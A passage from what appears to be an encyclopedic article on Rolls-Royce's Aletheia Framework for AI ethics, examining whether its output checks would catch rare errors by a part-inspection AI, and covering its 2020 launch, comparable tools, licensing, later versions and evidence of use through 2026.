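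He had a point about the snapshot, and it is reasonable to judge an inspector by results, since nobody can see directly how a human inspector reaches a decision. Despite what East said, the framework also covers more than outputs, as several requirements deal with training data and the origin of the algorithms.

"Completely" is much harder to defend. If one part in a hundred is cracked, as before, and the AI misses one crack in 200, then 20,000 parts will include 200 cracked ones, and on average the AI will pass one of them as sound. The sense check won't catch the error, because 199 rejections look much like 200. The continuous test will pass, because the program is working as well as it ever did. The count and the transmission will also be correct.

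That leaves the independent check, which would have a 5 per cent chance of catching the missed part if it covered a random 5 per cent of the parts and never missed a crack itself. On average, the first cracked part it caught would be the twentieth that the AI had passed. By then the factory would have inspected 400,000 parts and released 19 cracked ones. The check is more likely to catch a missed crack if the AI gets much worse. If the AI began to miss one crack in 20, there would be ten misses in 20,000 parts and about a 40 per cent chance of finding at least one.

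Checking everything would solve most of this, and the 2020 text can be read as requiring it, because it calls for an independent assessment of "the same data". Rolls-Royce's *The Aletheia Framework 2.0* (2021) changed this to "a proportion of the same data" and added that a human could do it. The original wording makes sense for engine monitoring, where running a second algorithm on every flight costs little. In a factory, having a person inspect every part again would cancel the saving from the robot. The revised wording is more practical, but it sets no minimum, and a small sample is unlikely to catch rare mistakes.

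A company could instead measure the miss rate in advance, using parts with known cracks. To be 95 per cent confident that the AI misses no more than one crack in 200, the company would need to test it on about 600 cracked parts with no misses. The framework does not specify such a test or set a pass mark for any of its checks, so the person who signs the form has to decide how many misses are acceptable.

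Rolls-Royce later described the checks more modestly than East did. In its FAQ, the company says that if an AI fails them, they show "just that something has gone wrong", and it then has to find out why. That is a fair description of an alarm. The records kept under requirements 11 and 12 would help the company find the cause, though it may well have to open the black box after all. But it would start looking only if a check failed, and the cracked part in the example above would most likely leave the factory having passed every check.

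## Launch in 2020 and what followed to 2026

Before announcing the framework, Rolls-Royce sent it to outside experts for what the company calls a peer review. The company chose the reviewers and has published neither their names nor their reports. Its descriptions of them also vary, though each may be incomplete. In September 2020 Rolls-Royce said they came from big technology firms, universities, government, and the car and drug industries. Three months later Glazier listed healthcare instead of the car industry, and a year after that the company's FAQ added lawyers and dropped government.

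According to Rolls-Royce, the reviewers "all came back and said they hadn't seen anything as concise and practical". One person, the British peer Lord Clement-Jones, has said publicly that he commented on the original version, though not whether he did so before or after publication. He chaired the Institute for Ethical AI in Education, and Rolls-Royce quoted him in a 2021 press release.

### The announcement and the publication

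East announced the framework on 2 September 2020 in his keynote at the AI Summit, part of London Tech Week, and promised to publish it later that year. He said it was so useful that everyone needed free access to it. "Some things you just need to give away," he said, and he expected the company to benefit indirectly through overall growth. Rolls-Royce planned to put more AI into its products, so it stood to gain if the public and regulators came to trust AI in general. East was also arguing that regulators should check an AI system's outputs instead of its algorithms, and his case would be stronger if many companies already worked that way.

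Rolls-Royce published the checklist in mid-December and named it after Aletheia, whom the company described as the Greek goddess of trust and disclosure (the word is usually translated as "truth"). The main aim was to reduce mistrust, which Rolls-Royce saw as one of the biggest barriers to the use of AI. East hoped for "a watershed moment", and in the foreword he called the framework "a new global standard" and wrote that organisations that followed it "can be sure that their AI project is fair, trustworthy and ethical".

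The press release also quoted Gabriela Ramos of UNESCO, the United Nations agency for education, science and culture, which was then running a worldwide consultation on AI ethics. She said that "in an initial exchange" the framework "has been shared with UNESCO", and that public and private bodies had to work together on AI ethics. She did not say that anyone at UNESCO had assessed or approved the framework.

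### Was it the first?

In September, Rolls-Royce said that AI ethics "for industrial contexts" had moved beyond theory for the first time, and that its five checks were the first step-by-step process for making sure an algorithm's results could be trusted. By December, Glazier was saying that "no other organisation had progressed as far as we had".

Canada's government already had a practical tool, the Algorithmic Impact Assessment. It is a questionnaire for departments that want software to make or support decisions about people, such as whether someone receives a benefit. The directive that requires it took effect in April 2019 (Kaye, *AI Governance on the Ground*, 2024), seventeen months before East's speech. The early version had about 60 questions and took at least 35 minutes to complete (OECD, *Algorithmic Impact Assessment*, 2019).

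The Canadian answers also affect what a department must do. The Government of Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool*, which describes the version in use in 2026, sets a maximum of 169 points for risk. A project with 90 points has 53 per cent of the maximum, which puts it in the third of four impact levels. If the project's safeguards earn at least 62 of the 77 points for mitigation, the department may deduct 15 per cent from the risk score. That leaves 76.5 points, or 45 per cent of the maximum, and the project drops to the second level. A human must make the final decision at the third level but not at the second, according to the 2023 version of the government's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making*. The Aletheia Framework has no scores and leaves such decisions to the person who signs the form.

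The EU's expert group on AI also had a checklist, the Assessment List for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence (ALTAI), and presented the final version on 17 July 2020, less than seven weeks before the keynote. More than 350 organisations and individuals had taken part in a trial of an earlier version, according to the European Commission's *AI HLEG*. The list has 63 questions by the count in *From P4 medicine to P5 medicine*, and several overlap with the five checks. Radclyffe, Ribeiro and Wortham (2023), in *The assessment list for trustworthy artificial intelligence*, quote one on whether the organisation has a clear way of checking that its AI does what it was meant to do. Others, reproduced in Issuu's *Human Agency and Oversight*, are about tracking accuracy and keeping a second system in parallel in case the first fails.

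ALTAI is less specific than the Rolls-Royce checklist on this point, however. An engineer who answers yes to the monitoring question still has to work out what to monitor. The five checks give the engineer a list, which includes re-running data with known answers and counting the assessments. (ALTAI's online version has a weakness of its own. It turns the answers into a diagram of strengths and weaknesses, but Radclyffe and colleagues found that users cannot see how much each answer counts.)

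Raji, Smart and colleagues (2020), a team based mostly at Google, set out a third method in *Closing the AI Accountability Gap*. It is a way for a company to audit its own AI before launch, and they borrowed much of it from aerospace. They recommended checklists, records that let an auditor trace a result back to its source, and failure modes and effects analysis, the method behind the PFMEA in Rolls-Royce's requirement 10. They advised against yes-or-no questions because people tend to tick them without thinking, a problem Rolls-Royce dealt with by demanding evidence.

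Raji and colleagues used failure analysis more broadly than Rolls-Royce did. Rolls-Royce's Requirement 10 covers hazards to human safety, while Raji and colleagues applied the method to ethical harm and knew of nobody who had done so before with AI products. One of their examples is software that screens families for child abuse, where a false alarm might separate a family that could have recovered and a missed case might leave a child injured or dead. But their examples were hypothetical and their audit takes place before a product is launched, whereas Rolls-Royce had been running its checks on data from real engines.

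*Ethics-Based Auditing of Automated Decision-Making Systems* (2021) lists more tools, including a Dutch impact assessment from 2018 and a 2019 toolkit from the accountancy firm PwC. The broad claim to have been the first to go beyond theory is therefore wrong. Canada, for example, had already legally required government departments to use its tool.

A narrower claim, that nobody else had published such a short checklist for industrial AI with continuous tests of the outputs, may well be true. None of the three tools above combines these features. But public documents can't show what other manufacturers were doing privately. According to the FAQ, Rolls-Royce asked the reviewers to compare the framework "with their own versions", so at least some of them already had one.

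### Free to use but not to adapt

The framework is free under a Creative Commons Attribution-NoDerivatives licence (CC BY-ND 4.0). Anyone may copy the checklist and pass it on unchanged, even for profit, as long as they credit Rolls-Royce. They may also alter it for their own use, but they need permission to share the altered version. For example, a hospital could rewrite requirement 4 to suit its nurses and use the result on its own wards, but it could not publish the new version for other hospitals without permission.

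Under the Rolls-Royce licence, outsiders can suggest improvements, but the company decides whether anyone may publish them. This is an odd choice for a document that Rolls-Royce released partly to invite "critique and collaboration from the global AI community". East had also told the AI Summit that he was "a strong believer in open source sharing", and open-source licences, such as the one Canada's questionnaire uses, let people share their changes.

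Rolls-Royce explains the licence more generously, saying that organisations may use the framework to "inspire" their own if they give credit, and it cites Clement-Jones's institute as an example. Copyright protects a checklist's wording but not its ideas, so anyone can write a new checklist using the same ideas. Permission matters for a close copy with changes, which is probably what most people wanting to adapt the framework would make.

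A fixed text has the advantage that nobody can remove the awkward requirements and circulate the rest as the Aletheia Framework, though the company's trademark on the name already gives it a way to stop that.

In the licence notice on its download page, Rolls-Royce also offers the framework without any guarantee of its "accuracy, completeness or fitness for purpose". Companies routinely attach such wording to free material, but it describes the framework more realistically than East's promise that users "can be sure".

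### Version 2.0 and the borescope form

By autumn 2021 people had downloaded the framework nearly 2,000 times, according to Gorski, and it had featured in a BBC documentary. The downloads show interest, but not how many people filled in the form.

Version 2.0 followed in December 2021, with a spreadsheet Glazier created for finding bias in an AI system's requirements, algorithms and data. Rolls-Royce had also tried the framework outside engineering. Musiio, a start-up whose AI catalogues music, completed a form and found that it could not yet afford some of the steps. A group of cancer specialists produced a version for oncology. When that work had only begun, one of them, Marianne Aznar of the University of Manchester, said that research in her field had mostly dealt with accuracy and predicted that the framework would help start discussions about other issues.

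The 2021 version relaxed some of the requirements. It accepts any "formal risk analysis", where the 2020 text specified a PFMEA. The analysis of changes to jobs must now be "early" rather than "very early", and the team can do it with "employees (or their representatives)", where it previously had to involve the representatives. A manager could therefore meet the requirement by talking to individual workers without involving a union. Rolls-Royce may have made this change for users such as Musiio, since few start-ups have unions. The company also added redeployment to the options that a team must consider, but the looser consultation requirement weakened the part of the framework on which it said it had worked most closely with its own unions.

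Rolls-Royce also published its own completed form for the Intelligent Borescope, which technicians use to inspect engines still on the aircraft. The form describes people climbing inside the fan case in wind, rain or temperatures of 50 degrees. The tool shows the operator where to point the probe and marks features in the images. It is faster than the old method, but each inspection still needs two operators.

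Some of the answers would not satisfy a strict auditor. The answer to requirement 30, on the accountable business owner, contains no name, though Rolls-Royce may have removed one before publication. It describes the inspector as making the final decision and leaves out the manager who chose to use the tool. The answer on the transmission check describes how the tool stores data and keeps a log, but includes no test for corrupted files. For requirement 11, on the origin of the algorithms and any bias in them, the team wrote only that development "follows the Rolls-Royce software standards".

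The borescope is also a much easier case than the one that led to the framework, because a person still gives the verdict. In May 2026 the download page offered completed forms for the borescope, Musiio and oncology, but none for the robot inspection of critical parts. So outsiders can't see how Rolls-Royce answered the hardest questions, such as how the robot's accuracy compared with an inspector's or what served as the independent check.

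### R2 Factory and the work on certification

On 31 March 2022 Rolls-Royce launched R2 Factory, a business created out of R2 Data Labs, with Gorski as chief executive. It had 55 staff and a six-floor headquarters in central London, and it sold help with data and AI to other industrial companies. Rolls-Royce cited the Aletheia Framework as part of the team's record. On 11 May 2023 Rolls-Royce, under its new chief executive, Tufan Erginbilgic, said it would close the business, as *Rolls-Royce to close R² Factory* (2023) reported.

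Glazier's work continued, because he belonged to the digital team in civil aerospace. He told UNSW BusinessThink that the Aletheia Framework was now one of six frameworks. The other five were meant to provide "a route to certification of AI" for safety-critical work. Only Aletheia, the ethical framework, was free. He had discussed the route with three regulators and the Ministry of Defence, and said the regulators were "very positive".

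It is unclear how far this work has got. The OECD's 2023 biography of Lee Glazier credits him with "a complete assurance process for safety critical AI". MIT Technology Review's 2024 biography describes a system called QA4AI that "is proposed" for fully automated AI, possibly including safety-critical uses. Neither biography mentions an AI system that a regulator has approved on the basis of this work.

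The five extra frameworks also cast doubt on East's claim that the five checks were enough for complete trust. Even if regulators want more proof than the company needs for itself, a robot that passes or rejects critical parts has to meet the regulators' standard too, so the free checklist was at best part of what the original proposal required.

### Signs of use by 2026

In late 2021 Rolls-Royce said it was making the framework part of a set of internal checks called the Digital Product Integrity Passport. It was applying these checks to AI for supply chains and engine design as well as to the borescope. Glazier recalled that some staff had reacted with "Oh no, not another piece of governance", but said there was little resistance overall.

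There is little later evidence that the company uses the framework. In May 2026 its website still said "We're using it in our business", but the same page expressed hope that ethical AI would help the world recover from Covid-19, so the text was probably several years old. *Intelligent borescope method*, a 2025 company article by Hresko, describes how AI now checks turbine blades for wear and doesn't mention the framework. The omission proves little, because the article is aimed at airlines, which may not care whether the engineers used the framework.

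There is no known independent assessment of the framework. Thomas (2024) listed it as guidance in *Rolls Royce Aletheia Governance Framework*, on a website where professionals share resources, but the description there is Rolls-Royce's own.
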